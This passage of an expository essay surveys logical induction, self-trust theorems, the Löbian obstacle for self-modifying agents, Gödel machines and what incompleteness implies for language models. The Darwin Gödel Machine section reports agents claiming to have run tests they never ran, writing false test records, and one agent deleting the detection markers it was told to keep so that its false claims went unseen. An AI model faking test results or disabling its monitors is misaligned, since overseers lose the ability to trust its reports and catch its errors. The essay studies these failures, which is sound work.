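*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and revises them every day. Unlike the 2013 reasoner, it is computable. A slow process supplies it with theorems, for example by listing on day n every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Meanwhile, the algorithm estimates which other sentences are true.

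They treat each probability as a price. If the reasoner gives A a probability of 0.6, anyone can buy or sell a share in A for 60 cents, and the share is worth a dollar if A is true. A trader is a program that looks at the prices each day and decides what to buy and sell. It must choose its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" were always 50 cents. A trader could buy one share a day, risk a limited sum until the proof appeared, and make 50 cents on every share it bought afterwards. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader of this kind can exploit the market. A reasoner that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor.

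The sentence H seems to make this impossible. If the price of H is below 50 cents, H is true and traders profit by buying it. If the price is 50 cents or more, H is false and they profit by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must therefore make no trade at some price in between. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and searches for prices at which it makes no trades.

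For a sequence of sentences like H, one for each day, the prices converge to 50 cents. The exact price on a given day still determines whether that day's sentence is true, but traders cannot react sharply enough to profit from this. If the proportion of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to one half.

More generally, if an inductor repeatedly gives about 80 percent to sentences in an easily generated sequence, and PA proves or disproves each one, then about 80 percent of those sentences are true in the long run, provided that the proportion converges. It may not converge if, for example, the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block have the same truth value, determined by a digit of π that is too hard to compute. The inductor should give each sentence 50 percent, but most of the sentences so far may be true after one block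 and false after the next.

Logical inductors also trust their later probabilities. Let A be a sentence that the inductor considers on day n, and let w be a weight that depends on the probability it will give A on some later day. The weight is 0 if that probability is p or less, 1 if it is at least slightly greater than p, and rises steadily from 0 to 1 in between. Counting A as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, the self-trust theorem states that

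expected value of (w × A) ≥ p × expected value of w,

up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. Both expected values use the inductor's probabilities on day n. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give A a probability above p, it already gives A at least p on that supposition.

This is one half of Christiano's calibration condition, with w replacing the sharp statement S1. Applying the theorem to not-A gives the other half. The weight w changes gradually, which prevents the breakdown at boundaries. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same method, describes this as limited-precision access to later beliefs.

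So a reasoner can have considerable trust in itself without contradiction, and a program can implement such a reasoner. But the theorem is only about what happens eventually. If we replaced all of an inductor's probabilities on day 23 with zeros, the inductor would still satisfy the criterion. The theorem gives no useful bound on how long the inductor takes to become trustworthy, so the inductor cannot use it to decide whether to trust its probabilities today. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical.

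### Why the inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent

If PA is consistent, a logical inductor over PA learns to assign high probability to finite versions of that claim. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1. A program that assumed every theory to be consistent until refuted would do the same. But if an efficient program generates a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor also learns to assign high probability to their inconsistency, often long before anyone could find the contradictions.

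The inductor's probability for the general statement Con(PA) also converges, but to a number below 1. Suppose a trader with one dollar bets on "PA is inconsistent". It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than a dollar in total. If the price fell toward zero, the trader's holdings would grow without limit. PA never refutes "PA is inconsistent", so PA's theorems never rule out that each share is worth a dollar. The trader would therefore exploit the market, which an inductor doesn't allow, so the price has to stay above some positive number.

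Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can have coherent beliefs in the limit and also approach certainty in every true Π1 sentence as it sees all of the sentence's instances. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed approaching certainty in this way as a general requirement for reasoners. Here, the requirement would mean that the probability approaches 1 as the inductor sees more and more proofs without a contradiction.

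To make the inductor assume that PA is consistent, we can use its conditional probabilities given Con(PA). These form a logical inductor over PA plus Con(PA). By the same argument, this new inductor never becomes certain that the stronger theory is consistent. We could add that assumption too, but the same limit would apply to the resulting theory, so we get a tower of theories again, this time with degrees of confidence.

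### Putnam's argument about inductive reasoning

In *Reflexive reflections* (1985), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a limit like Gödel's applies to all our reasoning, including reasoning from evidence that falls short of proof. If he is right, we cannot escape the limit by relying on such evidence instead of proof. Buechner sets out the argument in detail in *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments* (2020).

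Suppose a program M describes how we ought to reason, so that a belief is justified if and only if M accepts it on the evidence. Gödel's construction gives a mathematical sentence that is true if and only if M does not accept it on any evidence. Buechner calls it the Computational Liar, or CL. The argument continues as follows:

1. If M accepts CL on some evidence, CL is false. M then justifies us in believing a mathematical falsehood.
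2. We are therefore justified in accepting M as a description of good reasoning only if we are justified in believing that M never accepts CL.
3. But the belief that M never accepts CL is the belief that CL is true.
4. If this belief is justified, M accepts it, since M accepts everything that we are justified in believing. By step 1, CL is then false.

Putnam concludes that if M describes how we ought to reason, we can never be justified in believing that it does. The argument does not require that M be short enough for anyone to read, or that humans know anything a machine cannot. Putnam adds that for a reasoner with degrees of confirmation, we can replace "is justified" in CL with "has instance confirmation greater than .5". With that change, CL closely resembles H.

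Buechner doubts that arithmetic can define "justified". A formal theory of evidence might capture some uses of the word, but Putnam would have to show that arithmetic can express the word's meaning fully enough for Gödel's construction to apply. This objection does not apply to a machine whose program determines which beliefs the machine accepts, because arithmetic can describe the program.

Buechner's second objection draws on the logician Georg Kreisel, who pointed out in 1972 that Gödel's theorem does not rule out nonmathematical evidence that a system is sound. If some methods of inquiry fall outside Putnam's argument, he says, people and machines can both use them to support the consistency of the rest with less than mathematical certainty. Kreisel was skeptical about inductive evidence, because we have little experience of establishing soundness this way and no statistical principles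 for judging whether a whole system is sound or only part of it. He thought confidence in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* came from reflecting on what its terms mean.

Buechner argues that if no methods escape, the result is absurd. We could not prove that any method of reasoning is consistent, including the one we used to understand Gödel's theorem, so nothing we believe would be justified. But this assumes that a method can justify beliefs only if we can prove it is consistent. Buechner rejects a similar standard elsewhere in the paper, where he says that mathematical certainty is too much to demand from cognitive science.

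Step 2 is more open to objection. It assumes that a description of good reasoning must never lead us to accept a mathematical falsehood. But good reasoning from incomplete evidence sometimes leads to false conclusions, even in mathematics. Someone who accepts this could have strong evidence that M describes good reasoning while remaining undecided about CL, much as a logical inductor assigns a probability of about one half to sentences like H. Putnam's argument does show that nobody can accept M and also be confident that M never goes wrong about CL.

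Timothy McCarthy (2018), in *Normativity and Mechanism*, finds a different limit on models of mathematical reasoning that can withdraw earlier conclusions. He requires a degree of coherence among the different courses a reasoner's thinking could take, and shows that a model meeting this requirement cannot capture certain very elementary inductive inferences if it revises its conclusions by a mechanical rule.

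### The Bayesian who is certain of being calibrated

In 1982, the statistician Philip Dawid proved a theorem that seems to suggest the opposite. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, he considered a forecaster who states a probability of rain each day. She starts with a single coherent assignment of probabilities to every possible sequence of weather, and gets each forecast by updating it on the weather so far.

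Dawid proved that this forecaster gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. She is certain, for example, that if she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain on infinitely many days, it will rain on 30 percent of those days in the limit. She is also certain that her average forecast will match the frequency of rain over any other infinite selection of days, as long as each day is selected using only information she has when she makes the forecast. By her own probabilities, each forecast has an expected error of zero given everything that came before, so she expects the errors to average out to zero.

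The forecaster's certainty that she is calibrated follows from the rules of probability, not from an axiom stating that she is reliable, and she would have it whatever probabilities she started with. Suppose one forecaster says 70 percent every day, and another says 20 percent every day because she started with different probabilities. Both are certain that they are calibrated, but at most one of them can be right. Their certainty is no evidence that either is reliable, just as a machine's perfect record is no evidence if the machine would have marked all its answers correct whether or not they were.

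A simple program can make any such forecaster badly calibrated. Suppose the program controls the weather in a simulated world, and makes it rain on the days when her forecast probability of rain is below one half and stay dry on all the others. Her forecasts give each day's actual weather a probability of at most one half, so she gives the weather of the first 100 days a probability of at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. She is therefore certain in advance that this sequence will not happen. If she knew about the program, she would face the same problem as a reasoner trying to assign a probability to H.

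A logical inductor handles such cases better because its calibration theorem is weaker. The theorem covers only selections whose weights change continuously with the forecasts, which excludes a sharp selection such as "all the days when the forecast was below one half". A continuous weight can fall steeply near one half but cannot jump, so two forecasts on either side of one half get nearly the same weight if they are close enough together.

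The philosopher Gordon Belot objected to results of this kind in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), whose title uses an old word for pride. He mainly targeted theorems showing that Bayesian agents are certain their opinions will converge to the truth. For many questions, an agent that stays open to changing its mind can be misled again and again, because every finite record of data has some continuation that will mislead it. Belot showed that such an agent fails to converge to the truth for typical sequences of data, in a topological sense of "typical", yet must give this failure a probability of zero. He concluded that the theorems are a liability for Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because they mean that Bayesian agents must have a kind of arrogance.

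A Bayesian can reply that a set of sequences may be topologically large and still very improbable. If we toss a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will converge to one half with probability 1, but in topologically typical sequences it does not converge at all. So Belot's result does not show that the agent will probably fail. Adam Elga gave another reply in *Bayesian Humility* (2016). The theorems assume countable additivity, the rule that when the possibilities in an infinite list exclude one another, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians who do not think rationality requires this rule can doubt that they will converge.

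Neither reply turns the forecaster's certainty into evidence. Her certainty assumes that her initial probabilities describe the weather correctly, and a stated probability may leave out the chance that such an assumption is false. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives an example from number theory. A number near x has a probability of about 1/ln x of being prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we get a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. The same method gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime. But one of x and x + 1 is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

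## Can an agent rely on its own future conclusions when it acts?

An agent that acts only on what it has proved cannot, in general, prove that its later actions will be safe, even if it will keep the same rule and axioms. In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, for agents that rewrite their own programs or build successors. An agent "tiles" if it approves of building agents much like itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. An agent that weighs probabilities does not face the obstacle in this form, but the known proofs that such agents tile need strong assumptions.

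### Where the proof fails

Suppose a machine M₁ controls the valves in a chemical plant, and moves a valve only after proving in F that the action is safe. M₁ wants to hand over to a faster machine, M₂, which uses the same F and follows the same rule. Handing over is also an action, so M₁ must first prove that it is safe. It might reason as follows:

1. If I hand over, M₂ will decide what happens to the valves.
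2. M₂ carries out an action b only after finding a proof in F that b is safe. So if M₂ does b, F proves "b is safe".
3. If F proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
4. So everything M₂ does will be safe, and I can hand over.

M₁ can establish lines 1 and 2 by reading M₂'s program. Line 3 is the reflection principle for F, applied to sentences of the form "b is safe". By Löb's theorem, F proves line 3 for a particular b only if it also proves that b is safe. M₁ could therefore justify the handover by proving in advance that each action M₂ might take is safe, but then it would be doing M₂'s work. To avoid this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. They called this requirement the Vingean principle.

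The same argument applies if M₂ is simply M₁ tomorrow. If F is sound, M₂ will never take an unsafe action, and an engineer who trusts F can see this. But M₁ cannot prove it, so it has to turn down a safe successor.

### An assistant that only proves theorems

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that the problem arises even if the other machine never acts. Suppose a machine M may perform some action once it has established a sentence A. M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in F, the system M itself uses, and the assistant reports a proof of A. M knows that the assistant reasons correctly in F, but it can conclude from the report only that F proves A (□A). To infer A from □A, M would need the reflection principle. Without it, M has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will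 succeed.

M can have the same problem without an assistant. It may have a short proof that some procedure would produce a proof of A, even though the proof of A would be too long for any computer to write out.

This often matters little because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The difficulty is serious when the proof is too long to check or does not exist yet, as with M₂'s future actions.

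The simplest repair is to program M to accept □A wherever it would accept A. Weaver gives two cases that this doesn't cover. M might prove that either A is true or F proves A, without being able to tell which. M might also prove that, for every number n, F proves A(n), but be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n. This happens when A(n) is "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in F", because the statement that A(n) holds for every n is then Con(F).

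M also cannot ignore the words "F proves" wherever they occur. PA proves the true sentence "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves that 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves that" from both halves gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver's solution is to add a symbol, As, to the language. As(A) means that A is assertible, in the sense that it has a perfect rational justification. The extended system has the axiom A → As(A) for every sentence A, but not the converse, As(A) → A. Adding the converse would amount to assuming that every justification is valid, including those that depend on the converse itself. The system also omits the law of excluded middle (A or not-A) for sentences that contain As.

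These restrictions prevent the usual paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the axiom, but L says that it is not assertible, so the system proves not-L. With the converse axiom, the system could then infer from not-L that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L, so it would contradict itself. Without the converse, the argument ends at not-L.

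A final axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. The system can then reason through any of its own proofs line by line and conclude that the last line is assertible, so it proves that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible, though not that it is consistent.

Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that whenever A permits an action, As(A) permits it too. M can now act on the assistant's report, because □A implies As(A), and Weaver shows that the new rule also works in the two harder cases.

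The drawback is that M's designer has to build in trust that M cannot prove is justified. If F is sound, this is safe, because the extended system never proves As(A) for a false sentence A of arithmetic. But it is not enough for F to be consistent. If F is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the extended system proves As(0 = 1). Since 0 = 1 implies everything, the system also proves As(A) for every A, so the new rule permits every action that any sentence could permit. Under the old rule, a machine with these axioms would make some mistakes, but it would still not act on sentences it couldn't prove.

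### Successors that act

Delegating actions is harder than delegating proofs because M₁ has to approve every judgment M₂ might make, not just a single theorem M₂ has already reported. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by letting M₂ think but not act or, if a machine is rewriting itself, by limiting which parts of its program it may change.

Another option is to give each successor a weaker system. If M₁ uses F₃ from the tower of theories, it can prove that F₂ is consistent. It can then trust F₂'s proofs of Π1 sentences, such as the claim that the pressure in a simulated plant stays below a limit at every step. So M₁ can approve an M₂ that uses F₂, M₂ can approve an M₃ that uses F₁, and M₃ can approve an M₄ that uses F. M₄ is at the bottom of the tower and can't approve a successor. Starting higher only postpones this. Even a machine that uses Fω has to choose some particular Fₙ for its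 successor, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. A chain of machines that started at the millionth level might never reach the bottom in practice, but each successor could prove less than the one before it, and a machine at the bottom would have to refuse a replacement for reasons unrelated to safety.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an infinite sequence of systems. Suppose the machines use systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each with an axiom stating that the next system's proofs can be trusted. The systems differ only in their numbering, so T₀ can prove that T₁ proves everything T₀ does. T₀ can therefore prove that its own proofs can be trusted, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

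They repaired the sequence by having Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For each n, a calculation confirms this condition, so every machine can trust its successor. T₀ cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, so it can no longer show that T₁ proves everything T₀ does. However, T₀ can still prove that if the condition always held, T₀ would be trusting itself. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZFC is inconsistent. A machine that used T₀ could go on building successors forever, but it would have to accept this conclusion, which is almost certainly false.

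Their other method, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ that stands for some unspecified whole number. A new axiom states that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1) is true. M₁ and M₂ both use this system, and both act only on a proof that an action is safe for κ steps. M₁ can prove that M₂ will have such a proof for any action it takes, and infers that M₂'s actions are safe for κ − 1 steps. Building M₂ takes one step, which makes κ steps in all, so M₁ may build M₂. M₂ can repeat the argument with the same rule to build its own successor.

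The axiom causes no contradiction if the original system is sound. When κ is 0, it requires nothing. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything the system proves is true when κ is n, so the new axiom is true when κ is n + 1. The system is therefore sound whatever number κ stands for, and an action it proves safe for κ steps is safe for any number of steps. We can see this from outside the system, but M₁ can't. A comment on the post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always build another like itself. The drawback is that M₁'s standard of safety refers to a number it knows nothing about.

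Weaver's own construction for successors that act is similarly odd, because it uses a sequence of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on that decreases forever. M₁ acts if it can prove that its goal is assertible to degree κ₁, meaning that As is applied κ₁ times, while M₂ must prove the same to degree κ₂. Each successor therefore appears to face a slightly stricter standard than the machine before it. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, but every finite part of the sequence is possible, so the system is consistent if the original one is. Weaver admits that these solutions have a "nonstandard flavor" and doubts that the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it, has a standard solution.

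### Changing the logic of belief

Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics avoid Löb's theorem by letting an agent believe something without believing that it does. In the stricter of his two logics, an agent believes A only if it considers it possible that it knows A. He rejects the stronger requirement that the agent believe it knows A, because an agent that took all its beliefs to be knowledge would be overconfident, and because Löb's theorem would apply again.

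This does not get M₁ past line 3. If M₂ acts on its beliefs, M₁ needs the principle that whatever M₂ believes is true, and Ahrenbach has such an axiom only for knowledge. M₁ could therefore trust an M₂ that acted only on what it knew, but that axiom helps make his logic inconsistent once self-reference is allowed. Removing Löb's theorem from a logic of belief prevents one contradiction but does not give the agent a reason to trust its successor.

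Christiano and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better by using arguments weaker than proofs. They describe a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical statement and a set of arguments about it and returns a probability. Later arguments may raise or lower that probability. Suppose someone shows the estimator an argument that a good argument for A exists, but not the good argument itself. An estimator that trusted itself would immediately become more confident of A. Weaver's M is in the same position when it hears from its assistant, except that M cannot use what the assistant reports.

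They think Löb's theorem probably doesn't apply to this kind of trust. The estimator treats the existence of an argument for A as a reason to believe A that other reasons can outweigh. It doesn't have to give a high probability to the statement "if a good argument for A exists, then A is true", which Löb's reasoning depends on.

For example, they sketch how a self-trusting estimator that accepts ZFC might come to believe that ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves that for every finite set of its axioms, there is a proof in ZFC that those axioms are consistent. The existence of each proof would persuade the estimator, so it would be almost sure that each finite set is consistent. Since there are only countably many such sets, it would be almost sure that they are all consistent.

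I think this conclusion would tell us little about ZFC. As with Artemov's selector proofs, one can make a very similar argument for any F with enough arithmetic, even an inconsistent one. An estimator that accepted F could therefore come to assign a probability close to 1 to F's consistency, and would lower it only if it found a contradiction.

Christiano and his colleagues present all this as speculation and know of no estimator with even the basic properties they want. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it could tell that its guesses about some kind of quantity were usually too low, it should already have raised them.

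### Trust between agents that maximize expected utility

Most agents that people design choose by comparing the expected results of their options, without waiting for a proof of safety. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removed an objection but did not show that such agents would trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give some first results on such trust, which they describe as mathematical sketches. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. An agent's properties tile if the agent, at each moment, trusts itself at later moments to keep them.

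Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. If the agent's utility depends only on how it behaves, and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way, then for every policy that involves self-modification there is an equally good one that doesn't. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

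Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying. The agent makes all its decisions at once, so it never has to rely on a decision it hasn't made. No realistic agent could work out in advance what to do in every situation, and the result does not meet the Vingean principle.

UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, while uncertain about its other actions. This is more realistic, but it can lead to a bad choice. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then loses its memory of the choice and must choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will probably press red on the other occasion, it presses red. Pressing green both times would earn it more, so an agent like this has a reason to modify itself.

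The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore assumes that the agent's separate choices do not conflict in this way. It also assumes that the agent knows its own decision rule, and that each self-modification changes only one response and doesn't force further modifications. The strongest assumption is that the agent estimates the value of its future choice to be at least as high as it would if it already knew what the choice was. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

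The assumption about future choices plays much the same role as line 3 of M₁'s proof. M₁ needed to know that its successor's proofs would be right, and the UDT agent needs to expect that its later calculations will find the best option. Unlike the reflection principle, this expectation doesn't lead to a contradiction by Löb's theorem. But it involves probabilities about the agent's own probabilities, and the framework that Christiano and others built for these in 2013 is not computable. Demski and his colleagues would like to use logical induction instead, but an inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so an agent shouldn't be bound by what it would have committed to at the start.

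*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a self-published manuscript that names no author, tries to weaken the assumption about future choices. It argues that if the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by at most ε, it will never prefer a self-modification by more than ε. It also argues that, under further conditions, the average error of an agent that learns from experience tends to zero.

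If the proofs are right, this makes the assumption much more plausible, but the total error can still be large when the average tends to zero. For example, if the error in round t is 1/√t, the average over the first 10,000 rounds is about 0.02, but the total is about 200 and grows without limit. A low average also doesn't help much if a single bad modification is permanent. As Demski and his colleagues point out, an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it has not yet seen all the consequences.

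### From proofs of improvement to tests

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program interacts with the environment while another searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's goals and its initial program. The machine switches to a new program when it proves that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Schmidhuber argued that every such change is optimal relative to the axioms, because continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better change later. He accepted that, because of Gödel's theorem, the machine must ignore improvements that it can't prove to be improvements.

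The Löbian obstacle seems to apply here too, because if the new program will also rewrite itself on the basis of proofs, the old program has to evaluate how good those later rewrites will be. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the 2013 draft, Yudkowsky calls Schmidhuber's criterion for switching underspecified.

Another criticism is that a proof about the world depends on assumptions about it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent of this type must assume prior probabilities for the environments it might be in and for the reliability of its own memory. These priors are arbitrary, so the agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

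The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the proofs with tests. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to a program are beneficial. Their system starts with a single coding agent, consisting of a language model and a program that lets it edit files and run commands. The language model stays the same throughout, and only the program around it changes. In each round, the system

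1. picks an agent from an archive, favoring those that score well and have few descendants,
2. has the agent examine its own failures on a coding benchmark, propose a change to its program and make that change,
3. tests the new agent on the benchmark, and
4. adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive also keeps agents with mediocre scores because they sometimes lead to better agents. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, compared with 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements included better file-editing tools and a procedure for generating several solutions and choosing among them.

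In another experiment, a score improved but the ability it was supposed to measure did not. The agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had not run, and even wrote false records of the results. Zhang and her colleagues asked the system to correct this fault. They detected false claims using markers that the program printed whenever it used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, even though it had been told to leave that code alone. It still made false claims, but the detector could no longer find them.

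*From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, lists self-confirming loops as a characteristic failure of such systems. It also says that the field's most neglected area is measuring self-improvement well enough for governance.

### Do small risks add up?

The success of the Darwin Gödel Machine supports the view that real agents never needed proofs to improve themselves. Readers of Yudkowsky's post had already raised similar doubts in 2013. One thought the model in the draft was one of perhaps ten billion equally plausible models of future AI, so work on it was unlikely to be relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that a realistic AI would look very different. He compared the problem to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a working chess program, he argued, but someone who can't give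 it is confused about chess.

His main reason for wanting something like proof was that risks accumulate. If each self-modification has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 300 of them safely is about 5 percent. Proofs avoid this problem because they all depend on the same axioms. If the axioms have a 1 percent chance of being false, the total risk from relying on them is about 1 percent, however many changes the agent makes. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* concludes that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents the agent's goals.

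Statistical methods can partly limit accumulated error. In 2025, Xuening Wu and colleagues proposed a "Statistical Gödel Machine", which accepts a change to itself only if tests show, at a chosen level of confidence, that the change is an improvement. It divides a fixed allowance for error among successive changes, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement stays below a limit.

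Suppose the total allowance is 1 percent, and we give half of it to the first change, a quarter to the second, and so on. Suppose also that we know the old program's success rate and accept a new program only if its measured rate is at least 5 percentage points higher. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,100 independent tests are enough for the first change and about 3,700 for the twentieth. Each halving of the allowance adds only about 140 tests, so this kind of guarantee remains practical.

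Guarding against rare disasters requires many more tests. If we use the same allowances to limit each new program's chance of causing a catastrophe, the tenth program must have a failure rate below about 1 in 100,000. We would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to establish this with 95 percent confidence, and more than 300 million for the twentieth program. The tests would also have to resemble the situations in which the program might fail, and the program must not be able to interfere with them.

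So tests are good enough for ordinary improvements, but Yudkowsky's worry still applies to rare and permanent harm. The criticism in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* limits how much proofs can help, since no proof can show that its axioms correctly describe a chemical plant or a software market. But Yudkowsky was considering changes inside a computer, where the axioms only have to describe how the chip and the program work. A proof that a new version leaves a certain part of the program unchanged needs no assumptions about the outside world, and the old version can find it without trusting the new version's reasoning. Preventing the missing markers wouldn't have required even a proof, because Zhang and her colleagues could have kept the code that printed the markers where the agent couldn't edit it. Weaver suggested this kind of restriction for machines that rewrite themselves.

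## What does incompleteness imply for learned systems such as language models?

Gödel's second theorem limits what a consistent formal system can prove, but the sentences a language model writes need not come from such a system. A language model is a neural network trained to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each step follows exact rules, but the rules don't guarantee that the resulting sentences are consistent with one another.

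### The program and its assertions

McDermott thinks people often confuse the rules a computer follows with the claims it makes. For example, his program that responds to every sentence P with "P and not-P" follows consistent rules, but the claims it prints are inconsistent.

McDermott then changes the program so that it responds "False" to "The earth is flat" and "True" to "The earth is not flat", but responds to all other sentences as before. In classical logic, its contradictions would imply every sentence, including that the earth is flat. The program doesn't draw such consequences, so its answers about the earth stay correct. Similarly, a language model can give incompatible answers to two questions without claiming that 0 = 1.

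To apply Gödel's theorem to a language model, we therefore have to choose a formal system:

| Formal system | Is it consistent? | What the second theorem implies about the model |
|---|---|---|
| PA, used to describe the model's computation | Yes, if PA is | Nothing about whether its answers agree |
| Everything that follows from the model's answers | Probably not | Nothing, because the theorem assumes consistency |
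| The logic in which the model writes formal proofs | Yes, as far as anyone knows | It cannot prove in this logic that the logic is consistent |

In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) applies incompleteness to language models by assuming that a model is "coherent" if its weights are fixed and it always picks the most probable token. But these conditions guarantee only that the model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same question. It could still always answer "yes" to both "Is A true?" and "Is A false?"

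For any program that lists sentences, there is a formal system with the same consequences. Chalmers cites a lemma of William Craig for this. Suppose the program lists A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. The nth axiom is then "Aₙ and Aₙ and ... and Aₙ", with n copies of Aₙ. To check whether a sentence is an axiom, we count the copies and run the program until it has listed that many sentences. The axioms only restate the program's assertions, so we can't use them to find out whether the assertions are true.

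Other equivalent systems may have fewer axioms, but Chalmers warned that a single rule may then be as hard to judge as the original program. The rule might amount to a whole neural network. So nobody can trust a language model's answers the way mathematicians trust PA, which is by understanding PA's axioms, and we have to rely on evidence such as the model's track record.

### All programs and one program

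In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

For example, suppose a program D could determine whether any given program ever prints a dangerous instruction. Given a program P, we could write a new program that runs P without showing its output and prints a dangerous instruction if P halts. We could then use D on the new program to determine whether P halts. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P, so D cannot exist.

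*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs meet a given standard of alignment. It adds that we can still build unlimited models that provably meet the standard, by combining operations already proved to be aligned. The paper therefore recommends designing models to be aligned from the start and requiring that they always halt.

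Some questions about a machine's behavior are decidable. For example, we can find out whether a program halts within 1,000 steps on a given input by running it for 1,000 steps. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) finds that we cannot in general use Rice's theorem to settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. So it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral, contrary to a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues.

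The theorem also doesn't prevent us from verifying one particular program. If a language model has fixed weights and a limit on the length of its prompts and answers, there are finitely many prompts and the computation for each one ends, so we could in principle check them all. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many for anyone ever to check, but the problem is still decidable. It can become undecidable if the model may write programs and run them without a time limit.

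Incompleteness also implies nothing about a model's error rate. "This model's answers match this answer key on 953 of these 1,000 questions" is a claim about a finite calculation, and Peano arithmetic proves every true claim of this kind. Such a proof does not establish that the key is correct or that the questions are representative.

*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) considers a stronger claim, that an agent's prediction errors will always stay within a fixed bound, which is a Π1 sentence. It argues that the agent's reasoning system is not guaranteed to verify such claims because it cannot prove its own consistency. There is indeed no guarantee, but a system that can't prove one Π1 sentence may still prove many others. For example, PA doesn't prove Con(PA), but it does prove that the square of every even number is even. An agent can also have a low error rate even if its errors sometimes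 exceed the bound.

### Can an accurate and trusted system match human reasoning?

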